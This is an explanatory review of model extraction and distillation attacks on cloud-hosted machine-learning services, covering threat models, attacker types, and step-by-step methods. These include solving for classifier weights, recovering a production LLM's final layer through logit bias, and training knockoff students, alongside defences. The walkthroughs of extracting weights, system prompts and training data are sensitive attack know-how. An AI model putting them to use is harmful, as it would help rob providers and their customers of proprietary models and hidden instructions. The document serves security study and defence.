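# Data and model theft from cloud-hosted machine-learning services: threat models, economic motives and defences

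## What a hosted model exposes and who might steal from it

Machine learning as a service means renting out trained models over the internet. The provider keeps the model on its own computers or a cloud company's, and customers send it inputs and pay for the answers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run such platforms, typically charging by the request (Zhao, Li and colleagues, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, 2025). Customers avoid the cost of building a model, and the provider never has to hand the model over.

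The separation between customers and the model is incomplete because each answer carries some information about the model. A customer who gathers enough answers can sometimes build a working copy or extract text that the provider never meant to release. Other attackers bypass the query interface and target the machines that host the model or the people who run them.

### From training to an answer

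A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, learns from examples labelled with the right category. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. The provider then loads the trained weights onto servers behind an API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests. A request and its answer are together called a query.

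Services differ in how much they return. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every category, then converts the scores into probabilities. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of disclosure: the winning label alone, the label with its probability, the top few labels with their probabilities, the probabilities of all labels, and the logits. A result such as "cat 70%, lynx 28%, lorry 0.1%" reveals more than the label "cat" because it also shows that the model treats cats as more like lynxes than lorries. *Caliber* (2026), a proposal for making model copying more expensive, notes that a copy learns far faster from full scores than from labels. Hiding the scores does not prevent copying, though, as *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reports that some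 attacks produce an almost identical copy from labels only.

For each token a language model writes, the software usually divides the model's raw scores, called logits, by a setting called temperature, turns them into probabilities, discards all but the most likely tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and draws a token at random according to them (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026, *Beyond Indistinguishability*). If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0 and the temperature is 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the software keeps only the top two, their probabilities become about 73% and 27%. The customer usually sees only the token drawn.

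Some APIs return token probabilities along with the text. Liu, Evans and Xiong list GPT-4 and Gemini as returning them for up to 20 tokens at each position, and GPT-5 and Claude as returning none. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers cut back this output because it helped people extract models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also replaced some models' reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its final answer) with summaries.

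### What there is to take, and by which route

The weights are the most valuable single item. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who obtains the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it without the provider monitoring its use. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), puts the size of a leading model at several terabytes, which makes theft "non-trivial but possible".

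A model's behaviour is a separate asset from its weights, because a rival can imitate the behaviour without holding the weights. The standard technique is distillation, which trains a student model on a stronger model's outputs. Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy an entire model. It lets a developer shorten or skip parts of its own training. Reasoning traces are especially useful for distillation because the student learns from them how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports a flaw that let researchers move OpenAI's traces between models.

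Training data can also leak through the answers, because language models sometimes repeat emails, code and long passages from it. Prompts can leak as well. A company that builds a product on a hosted model often places hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before each conversation, and these may contain a good deal of the company's work. Customers' own prompts may contain unreleased code or medical details, and leaking them mainly harms the customer.

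| Asset | Ordinary queries | Shared hardware and network | Break-in or insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact recovery for some small networks; much harder for large ones | Possible through side channels in some settings | Direct copying of the file |
| Behaviour | The main route: train a student on the answers | Indirect, through recovered weights or answers | Comes with the weights |
| Reasoning traces | Direct if visible; otherwise by coaxing the model to write out its working | Possible if traffic or memory leaks | Server logs |
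| Training data | Passages that the model repeats | Possible if stored data leaks | Copying from the developer or a data supplier |
| System prompts | Requests that get the model to disclose them | Possible if memory leaks | Configuration files and logs |
| Customers' prompts | Rare, barring a fault or later training on them | Clues in timing and message size | Server logs |

The table's third column covers side channels, which are unintended sources of information such as timing or power use. The route in the last column exposes every asset, and a thief who uses it to get the weights can then query the model privately, without limit, to look for training data.

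The table mostly leaves out research know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a valuable training method may fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Queries are a poor way to obtain such know-how, though stolen weights can reveal some of it.

### Stating the threat

Whether a service is secure depends on who attacks it, so security researchers begin with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, prior knowledge, access and budget. Access ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the model's weights, to black-box, where the attacker can only send queries. Most of the literature on hosted models concerns the black-box case.

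In *Just Ask* (2026), a study of system-prompt extraction, the attacker tries to recover the meaning of the hidden instructions. The attacker knows only that a language model sits behind a chat API. They can send any text and read the reply, but cannot see the model's weights or logits. Rate limits and cost cap the number of attempts. The attacker has no original to compare against, so success means that repeated attempts, made in different ways, yield consistent text.

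An attacker may already know something about the target. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish knowledge of the task from knowledge of the particular model, such as its architecture or training data. An attacker may learn about the particular model from public sources, because many commercial models start from a published one.

Libon and colleagues divide the attacker's budget into the number of queries and the number of distinct prompts. With 1,000 good mathematics problems and 5,000 queries, an attacker can ask each problem five times and keep a correct solution. A defence tested only against an attacker who asks once may therefore look stronger than it is. They also add an "interface profile", a list of what the API accepts and returns. One item is prefill, which lets the customer write the opening words of the model's answer; Anthropic dropped it from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards.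 Libon and colleagues count the attacker's own computing as free, which suits a study of API defences but would mislead anyone estimating the full cost of a copy.

The provider sees every query, along with the account, network address and timing. According to *Caliber*, it still cannot reliably tell extraction from heavy legitimate use, because the two overlap in volume and content.

### Who the attackers are

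A competitor wants a model's capabilities for less than it would cost to develop them. It can pay for millions of queries and has the staff and chips to train a model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models.

Resellers buy accounts or open them fraudulently, then sell access to customers the provider would refuse. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. A reseller may have no interest in building a model, but it can easily keep a copy of the prompts and answers it relays.

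A fellow tenant is another customer whose work runs on the same cloud hardware. This attacker may never query the target model, and instead looks for traces that the victim's work leaves in shared components.

Insiders start with legitimate access, so many technical barriers do not stop them. The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about several exotic attacks but largely agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' participants similarly rated human-intelligence threats to research secrets as highly feasible, even for the least capable class of adversary. Toner cites Linwei Ding, who took confidential files while working at Google, many of them about AI chips, and in January 2026 became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. In October, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta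 and Croxton, 2026) covered an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI, which led researchers to call for tighter limits on what employees can access.

States can use all of these routes. RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in, and sorts attackers into five classes, the most capable being well-resourced state operations. A state may also support theft by a company, though the evidence for this is thinner. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of distillation by six Chinese firms, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as lacking a factual or legal basis.

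### Three grades of copy

Jagielski and colleagues define three standards for judging a stolen copy, each stricter for the attacker to meet than the last. Here $f$ is the target model (the hosted model that someone tries to copy) and $g$ is the copy. For an input $x$, each model returns a list of probabilities, and $\arg\max$ picks the most likely label.

**Accuracy** is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the true label $y$, over examples from the real task $D_A$:

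$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}[\arg\max g(x)=y]$$

**Fidelity** is the share on which the copy agrees with the target, right or wrong, over some chosen set of inputs $D_F$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D_F}[\arg\max g(x)=\arg\max f(x)]$$

**Functional equivalence** requires identical outputs on every possible input $X$:

$$g(x)=f(x)\quad\text{for all }x\in X$$

If a spam filter labels 60 of 100 emails correctly, a copy that repeats all 100 of its answers, including the mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 60% accuracy. A second copy that labels every email correctly has 100% accuracy but only 60% fidelity, because it disagrees with the filter on the 40 emails the filter mislabels. Even the first copy may not be functionally equivalent to the filter, since the two could differ on the next email.

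A copy's accuracy and fidelity cannot differ as much when the target is accurate. On the same inputs, the copy's accuracy differs from the target's by at most the share of inputs on which the two disagree. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the target read house numbers in photographs with 97.36% accuracy. A copy trained using only 250 queries, along with unlabelled images, reached 95.82% accuracy and 96.38% fidelity.

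Fidelity also depends heavily on the test inputs. When the same researchers trained copies of a clothing classifier, the copies matched it on about 93% of ordinary test images, but on only 67% of images altered to cause mistakes and 60% of random noise. This lower fidelity is acceptable to a thief who wants a substitute product, but not to an attacker doing reconnaissance, who studies the copy in order to fool the original.

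A functionally equivalent copy of a model can still have different weights. In a common type of network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. An attacker therefore cannot determine from queries alone which version the provider holds.

These definitions fit classifiers best. Two language models can give equally good answers in different words, so measuring fidelity requires a way to quantify how much two texts or probability lists differ. Libon and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the student on school mathematics, which measures its accuracy but not how closely it resembles its teacher.

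### Four cases of "theft"

People use the word "steal" freely in American public debate. Axios used it in the headline *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), while the US National Security Agency's notice of the September advisory refers to "distillation campaigns". The provider keeps its model in all the cases below. It can lose exclusive control of the model or of what the model can do, except when a laboratory distils its own model.

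An employee who leaks weights comes closest to the ordinary meaning of theft. The employee has access for work but no permission to pass the file on, and gives away the weights themselves. Nobody can recall the leaked copies. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

A firm that pays for a model's answers and trains a rival model on them has received what the provider sold, so its fault lies in how it uses them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat such training as a breach of their terms, and "unauthorised distillation" is a more exact name for it than "theft". Using false identities or stolen payment details would be a separate wrong, even if the firm trained nothing.

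Now suppose a user publishes chats and a stranger trains a student model on them. The stranger may never have opened an account or agreed to the provider's terms, yet the student could be identical to the one in the previous case, trained on the same examples. If the stranger had paid the user to collect and post the chats, the distinction between the two cases would seem much weaker.

Finally, a laboratory can distil its own model. Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way from larger ones, and Anthropic calls the practice routine. The rival firm used the same method, but a laboratory needs nobody else's consent to distil its own model.

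Whether one of these acts is wrongful depends on whether the taker got the model itself or only its answers, whether the access was honest, and whether the taker had promised not to use the answers in this way, rather than on the training technique. China's Ministry of Commerce reasonably calls distillation a neutral technique, and the US agencies accept that it is legitimate in itself. The agencies object to false accounts and evasion of providers' controls, which the technique's neutrality does not excuse. How the law classifies each act is a separate question, and the answer differs under contract, copyright and trade-secret rules.

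## Recovering a model's parameters from its answers

Exact extraction means working out a hosted model's weights from its answers, usually by treating each answer as an equation with the weights as unknowns. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security in hosted AI, distinguishes it from distillation, which imitates the model. Exact extraction can cheaply recover all the weights of the simplest models, but it has so far recovered only one layer of large language models.

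### Solving for a simple classifier

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, which chooses between two categories. The model multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a constant called the bias ($\beta$), and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

An attacker who sees $p$ can undo the squeezing:

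$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+\beta$$

This is an ordinary linear equation with $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitably different queries are enough to find them all. Take a model with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5:

| Input | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $\beta=0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1+\beta=2.5$, so $w_1=2$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_2+\beta=-0.5$, so $w_2=-1$ |

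After three queries, the attacker can compute every other answer without paying for more queries. Even if the service rounded the probabilities to two decimals, the attacker would still recover weights of about 1.95 and −0.98.

On a range of two-category tasks, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's service. The number of queries depends on the number of inputs, not the amount of training data, so a model that was expensive to train can still be cheap to copy. With $c$ categories and $d$ inputs, the attack takes about $c(d+1)$ queries. A classifier of handwritten digits with 64 inputs and 10 categories therefore needs 650, and the researchers used that many to copy one from Amazon in 70 seconds for $0.07.

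Amazon's service made other models a little harder to copy because it first sorted numerical fields such as age into bands and gave each band its own weight. The researchers found the edges of the bands by varying one field until the answer jumped. They also noticed that the service set a field's bands to zero when the customer left the field out, so a query with only one field filled in gave an equation with a single unknown. Copying a model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. All the Amazon copies matched the originals on every input tested.

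BigML, a smaller service, let owners of decision trees charge other customers to use them. A tree applies a series of tests to an input and gives the same answer to every input that ends at the same leaf. Its output therefore changes in jumps, and an attacker cannot recover the tree by solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence score in each answer to identify the leaf, then changed one field at a time and found each threshold by binary search. They recovered a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves in 1,150 queries, and a larger tree built from a survey about steak in 4,013. At BigML's lowest charges, the queries for the credit-risk tree would have cost an attacker about 12 cents.

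For their online attacks on Amazon and BigML, the researchers used only models they had trained in their own accounts. The results show what the two services' interfaces allowed, and both companies learned of them before publication.

### Networks with hidden layers

A neural network passes its inputs through one or more hidden layers, so the equations are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues solved them approximately by adjusting a copy until its probabilities fitted the target's answers. They used 11,125 queries to copy a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, and the copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs. This method can produce weights that fit the answers well but differ from the target's.

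Later attacks made use of a common type of unit, the ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is a patchwork of flat pieces joined along creases, and at each crease one unit switches on or off. Suppose a unit in the first layer has weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, and the network multiplies its output by 3. The attack, which *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) sets out in outline, goes as follows:

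1. The attacker moves along a straight line of inputs and finds, by repeated halving, a point where the slope of the output changes. This point lies on the crease $2x_1-x_2+0.5=0$.
2. The attacker measures the slope on both sides, in each input direction. It changes by 6 along $x_1$ and by −3 along $x_2$, which gives the weights' ratio, 2 to −1. The position of the crease then gives the bias on the same scale.
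3. The attacker works out on which side the unit is active. Without this step, weights of (−6, 3) would explain the change in slope equally well.
4. Once the whole layer is known, the attacker can compute its output for any input, and repeats the procedure on the next layer.

The unknown scale does no harm, because the copy can still be functionally equivalent to the target.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this approach on a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters. With about 3 million queries, they produced a copy in less than an hour whose output never differed from the original's by more than $2^{-25}$, or about 0.00000003. But the running time grew exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a method whose running time grows only polynomially,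 and demonstrated it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

Other work has reduced what an attacker needs. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) recovered networks of up to 100,000 parameters from labels alone. Deep networks are still difficult to recover this way. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) handled networks with four and six hidden layers, but each layer was only 16 units wide. Defending the network during training has not worked well. TraintoDefend changes how similar the units' weights are, which makes it harder to tell which crease belongs to which unit. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeated this defence with a better way of grouping the creases.

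None of these attacks carries over to a commercial language model. They depend on making tiny changes to an input, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. Such models also contain other kinds of unit and more complicated layers, return answers of limited precision, and are thousands of times larger. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) adds that the fast ReLU attacks typically assume 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than the 16-bit arithmetic in the models it studied.

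### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoided most of these difficulties by starting from the model's last layer. Just before it answers, a language model computes a list of $h$ numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies that list by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. The hidden width $h$ is much smaller than $l$. In Meta's open model LLaMA 7B, $h$ is 4,096 and $l$ is 32,000.

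The logits are therefore highly redundant. For example, a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two might have a last layer that turns a hidden state $(a, b)$ into the logits $(a,\ b,\ a+b,\ 2a-b)$. One prompt gives (1, 2, 3, 0) and another gives (3, 1, 4, 5). A third gives (5, 5, 10, 5), which is twice the first plus the second. Every further answer will also be a weighted sum of the first two, so an attacker who sees only the answers can tell that the hidden width is two.

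In general, the attacker collects more than $h$ logit vectors from different prompts and makes them the columns of a matrix $Q=WH$, where $H$ holds the unseen hidden states. The rank of $Q$, its number of linearly independent columns, cannot exceed $h$, and in practice it equals $h$. Rounding errors make the rank hard to count directly, so the researchers used singular value decomposition, which orders the independent directions in the data by size, and looked for a sudden drop. For five of six open models, the estimate was within one of the true value. The exception was GPT-2 Small, estimated at 757 instead of 768 because it effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

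The same calculation yields the last layer itself, though only in the form $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $h\times h$ matrix. If the rest of the model produced $G^{-1}H$ instead of $H$, a last layer of $WG$ would give exactly the same answers:

$$WH=(WG)(G^{-1}H)$$

An attacker cannot distinguish the two from logits alone. The ambiguity disappears when a company has taken a published model and trained only a private last layer, because the attacker can then compute the hidden states locally and solve directly for $W$, which may be the only secret part of the model. *From Models to Services* lists this as a known attack on fine-tuned classifiers.

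Commercial APIs did not return full logit vectors, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. That was enough. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the usual favourite, $R$. If $y$ stands for the log-probabilities returned, the true gap between the logits of $R$ and token $i$ is

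$$z_R-z_i=y_R-y_i+B$$

Repeating this four tokens at a time covers the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
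| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For ada and babbage, the researchers also compared the recovered layer with the real one. After allowing for $G$, they found a typical error below 0.0007 per weight. They then deleted the data.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish a figure for gpt-3.5-turbo. They measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650 from nearly 6,000 answers. They argued that the true number was probably 4,096, since faulty answers can only raise the measurement and designers usually choose powers of two. The second argument is weak, because babbage-002's confirmed width of 1,536 is not a power of two. They also inferred from other models of that width that gpt-3.5-turbo used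 about 7 billion parameters for each token.

A rival gains little from these attacks. The last layer of LLaMA 7B holds about 131 million parameters, roughly 2% of the model, and is useless without the layers that feed it. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. Finlayson and colleagues thought customers could use the leak to check whether a provider had quietly changed the model.

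### Closing the leak

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, which made the attack more expensive but still possible. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. An attacker can raise the bias on a chosen token until it becomes the most likely; if that takes a bias of 3, the token's logit was 3 below the original top token's. This works even when the API returns no probabilities, though Carlini and colleagues estimate that it then costs about ten times as much. Finlayson and colleagues, assuming a less efficient search, estimate an increase of about thirtyfold, from $512 to $16,384 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo.

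Removing logit bias would stop every version of the attack known in 2024. Customers use it to block unwanted words and control the form of an answer, so Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens. They also showed that a provider could disguise a model's width by adding dummy dimensions to the last layer, which made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 dimensions wide.

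Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, proposed altering the logits so that their rank no longer reveals the model's width. Several obvious ways fail. An attacker can average out fresh random noise by repeating each prompt. Adding the same noise to every answer leaves the rank essentially unchanged. Sorting the noise into the same order as the logits preserves the order of the tokens, but the sorted noise itself reveals the width.

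Their method therefore derives the noise from the hidden state and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so repeating it does not help an attacker, and different prompts get unrelated noise. Before adding the noise, the provider multiplies the logits by a factor between 1 and 4 and applies the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$. This widens the gaps between the leading tokens, so the noise is less likely to reorder them. The best version then adds Gaussian noise to a quarter of the tokens.

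On Mistral-7B, an open model, that version withstood every attack the researchers tried, even though they gave the attacker complete logit vectors. It lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 57.78% to 56.55%. Adding the same noise without the softplus step also stopped the attacks but cut accuracy to 55.28%, and stronger noise cut it to as little as 44.75%.

The accuracy figure understates the harm to some customers. A multiple-choice test depends mainly on which answer scores highest, and the defence largely preserves that order. But on average it moves half of the total probability to different tokens, so anyone who uses the probabilities as a measure of confidence would get misleading numbers. Text sampled at ordinary settings could also change. The researchers' test of writing quality found no loss, but it used a very low temperature, at which the model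 almost always picks the most probable token. They do not prove that a cleverer attack would fail, and the defence protects only architectural details, since a rival can still train a student model on the text.

### The rest of the network

It may eventually be possible to recover the unknown matrix $G$. Many providers store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and Carlini and colleagues point out that only one choice of $G$ should then produce valid values, although finding it is very hard in general. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) tested another method in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Language models normalise the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, which confines the logits to the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse, and the shape of the ellipse reveals more about that layer. They calculated this shape for a model of width 64. The number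 of queries grows at least with the cube of the width, and for a width of 4,096 the cube is about 69 billion.

Work on the deeper layers has advanced quickly in 2026, but only under laboratory conditions. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) dealt with the attention part in a simplified setting that it describes as having no immediate implications. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) recovered isolated feed-forward parts.

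In December, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete block of just over a million parameters in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. They needed less than half a query per parameter, since each answer was a list of 256 numbers. The copy's output was within 1% of the original's even when the target ran in 16-bit arithmetic, so low precision no longer looks like much of a safeguard by itself. The attacker knew the architecture, could feed in any list of numbers instead of real tokens, and saw the block's raw output. A customer of a commercial API has none of these advantages and would face dozens of blocks at once. Zheng and colleagues note a concurrent attack on several layers together, which worked on small synthetic models but required 128-bit arithmetic and even fuller outputs.

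A customer can therefore still completely recover a logistic regression or a small decision tree if the service returns precise scores, and a ReLU network of around a million parameters if the service also accepts arbitrary numerical inputs. Researchers have recovered only the hidden width and the last layer up to $G$ from a commercial language model, and only through an API that offers logit bias. Customers still cannot use queries to recover the attention and feed-forward weights, which make up nearly all of the model. A rival who wants the model's capabilities must steal the stored file or train an imitation.

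## Training a rival model on another model's answers

Copying by training treats a target model's answers as labelled examples for a student model. There are no equations to solve, so the method works on models far too large for exact extraction, and the student can have a different architecture from the target. The work has four steps:

1. Choose inputs. The attacker gathers photographs, sentences or prompts, or writes a program that generates them.
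2. Collect answers. Each query adds one training example.
3. Train the student. The attacker usually starts from a published model, which already handles images or language in general, and trains it on the collected pairs.
4. Choose better inputs. The attacker looks for inputs on which the student is unsure or disagrees with the target, spends the next part of the budget on them, and trains again.

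Some attacks leave out the fourth step and buy all their answers at once.

### Matching probabilities and matching text

Training needs a measure of how far the student's answers are from the target's. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the standard measure for classifiers in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to compress large models into small ones that cost less to run, and to teach the small models which categories are similar, which the large models' probabilities for wrong answers reveal.

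Many of those probabilities are too small to affect training much. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the teacher's logits $v_i$ by a temperature $T$ before converting them:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Suppose the logits for "cat", "lynx" and "lorry" are 10, 5 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the resemblance between cats and lynxes becomes a substantial part of what the rival model learns.

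The student computes its own probabilities $q_i$ from its logits $z_i$ at the same temperature, and training minimises the cross-entropy between the two lists:

$$L=-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i$$

Each training step changes the student's logit for category $i$ in proportion to $(p_i-q_i)/T$, where $p_i$ is the teacher's probability and $q_i$ is the student's. If the teacher gives "lynx" 24% and the student gives it 10%, the step raises the student's logit for "lynx". At high temperatures, the change is approximately proportional to $(v_i-z_i)/(NT^2)$ for $N$ categories, provided the teacher's logits $v_i$ and the student's logits $z_i$ each average zero. Training then amounts to copying the teacher's logits. A developer who has the correct labels can add a second cross-entropy term for them at a temperature of 1. The developer then needs to multiply the first term by $T^2$, because its influence otherwise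 shrinks as the temperature rises.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 mistakes on the test set. A smaller one made 146 after learning from the correct labels alone, and 74 after also learning from the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. When they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples and then raised its bias towards answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities for other digits, such as a 2 that looks slightly like a 3. This matters because an attacker seldom has examples of everything the target can recognise.

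An attacker can use the same objective on any classifier whose API returns the probability of every class. Taking logarithms of the probabilities recovers the logits up to a shared constant, which cancels in the temperature formula, so the attacker can then apply any temperature. If the API returns only the winning label, the attacker has to train the student as if that label had a probability of 1.

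Most language-model APIs leave the attacker with text. The student then learns to predict the target's answer one token at a time:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P_S(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the target's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $P_S$ is the student's probability. If the target's next token is "Paris" and the student gives it 20%, that position adds 1.61 to the loss. At 80% it adds 0.22. As with bare labels, the student needs more examples than it would with probabilities. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that matching a language model's full probabilities requires inside access, while training on its text works through an API. An API that returns probabilities for the top 20 tokens lets the student match part of the distribution.

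### The first experiments, on classifiers

Experiments from 2018 to 2020 established that a model can be copied by training another on its answers, though the targets were small by present standards. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested whether an attacker could copy an image classifier without knowing its training data, its architecture or what its categories meant. They trained four classifiers as targets, which recognised, respectively, 256 kinds of object, 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene and 5 grades of diabetic eye disease. For queries, they drew 60,000 photographs at random from ImageNet, a public collection.

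The copies reached 96%, 89%, 89% and 82% of the targets' accuracy, in that order. Only about 1% of the bird species had a matching category in ImageNet, and none of the eye-disease grades did. As with the missing 3s, the copies learned categories from the probabilities the targets gave to unrelated pictures.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing better inputs. Their program learned which kinds of photograph produced confident and varied answers from the target and exposed the student's mistakes, then sent more of those. When the pool included the target's own training images, this selection cut the queries needed for a given accuracy on birds from 60,000 to 10,000. With unrelated photographs, which is the realistic case, the gains were mostly small.

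Withholding detail from the answers made the copies less accurate but did not stop the attack. On the 256-category task, student models trained on labels alone reached 76–84% of the accuracy of a student trained on full probabilities. Returning the top two probabilities raised this to 91%, and rounding every probability to two decimals left it at 99%. The researchers also copied a commercial service that describes faces. For $30 in queries, their copies reached 76–82% of the service's accuracy, measured on test sets that the researchers had to build from the service's own answers.

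The Knockoff Nets attack depends on a good starting model. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-tested the attack, notes that the attacker builds on a published network and needs the API to return complete probabilities. According to a later survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the re-test found good performance when both the target and the copy had started from pretrained networks. Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a standard test attack, for example in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

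A shared starting point also explains the results of *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019). They used mostly nonsense queries to copy services built on BERT, a published language model that developers adapted to narrow tasks. Each query was a string of words picked at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary. For question answering, they made the question from random words in the passage, put a word such as "what" in front, and added a question mark. In a second set of tests, they used real sentences or passages from Wikipedia, but the questions were still nonsense.

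| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's score | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | Training failed | 66.8 |
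| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | Not reported | 72.7 |

The scores are percentages correct, except on the answer-finding task, where they measure word overlap with the right answer. Hiding the probabilities lowered the copies' scores by less than one percentage point on each classification task. The difference from *Knockoff Nets* probably arises because these tasks have only two or three possible answers, so returning only the label withholds much less information than it does with 256 categories.

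The copies were accurate but did not closely replicate the target. On new nonsense questions, the answer-finding copy trained on nonsense scored only 50.5 for overlap with the target. One reason is that a target's answers to nonsense are partly arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the target that differed only in their random starting values, and these scored 41.2 for overlap with one another on nonsense questions but 90.4 on real ones.

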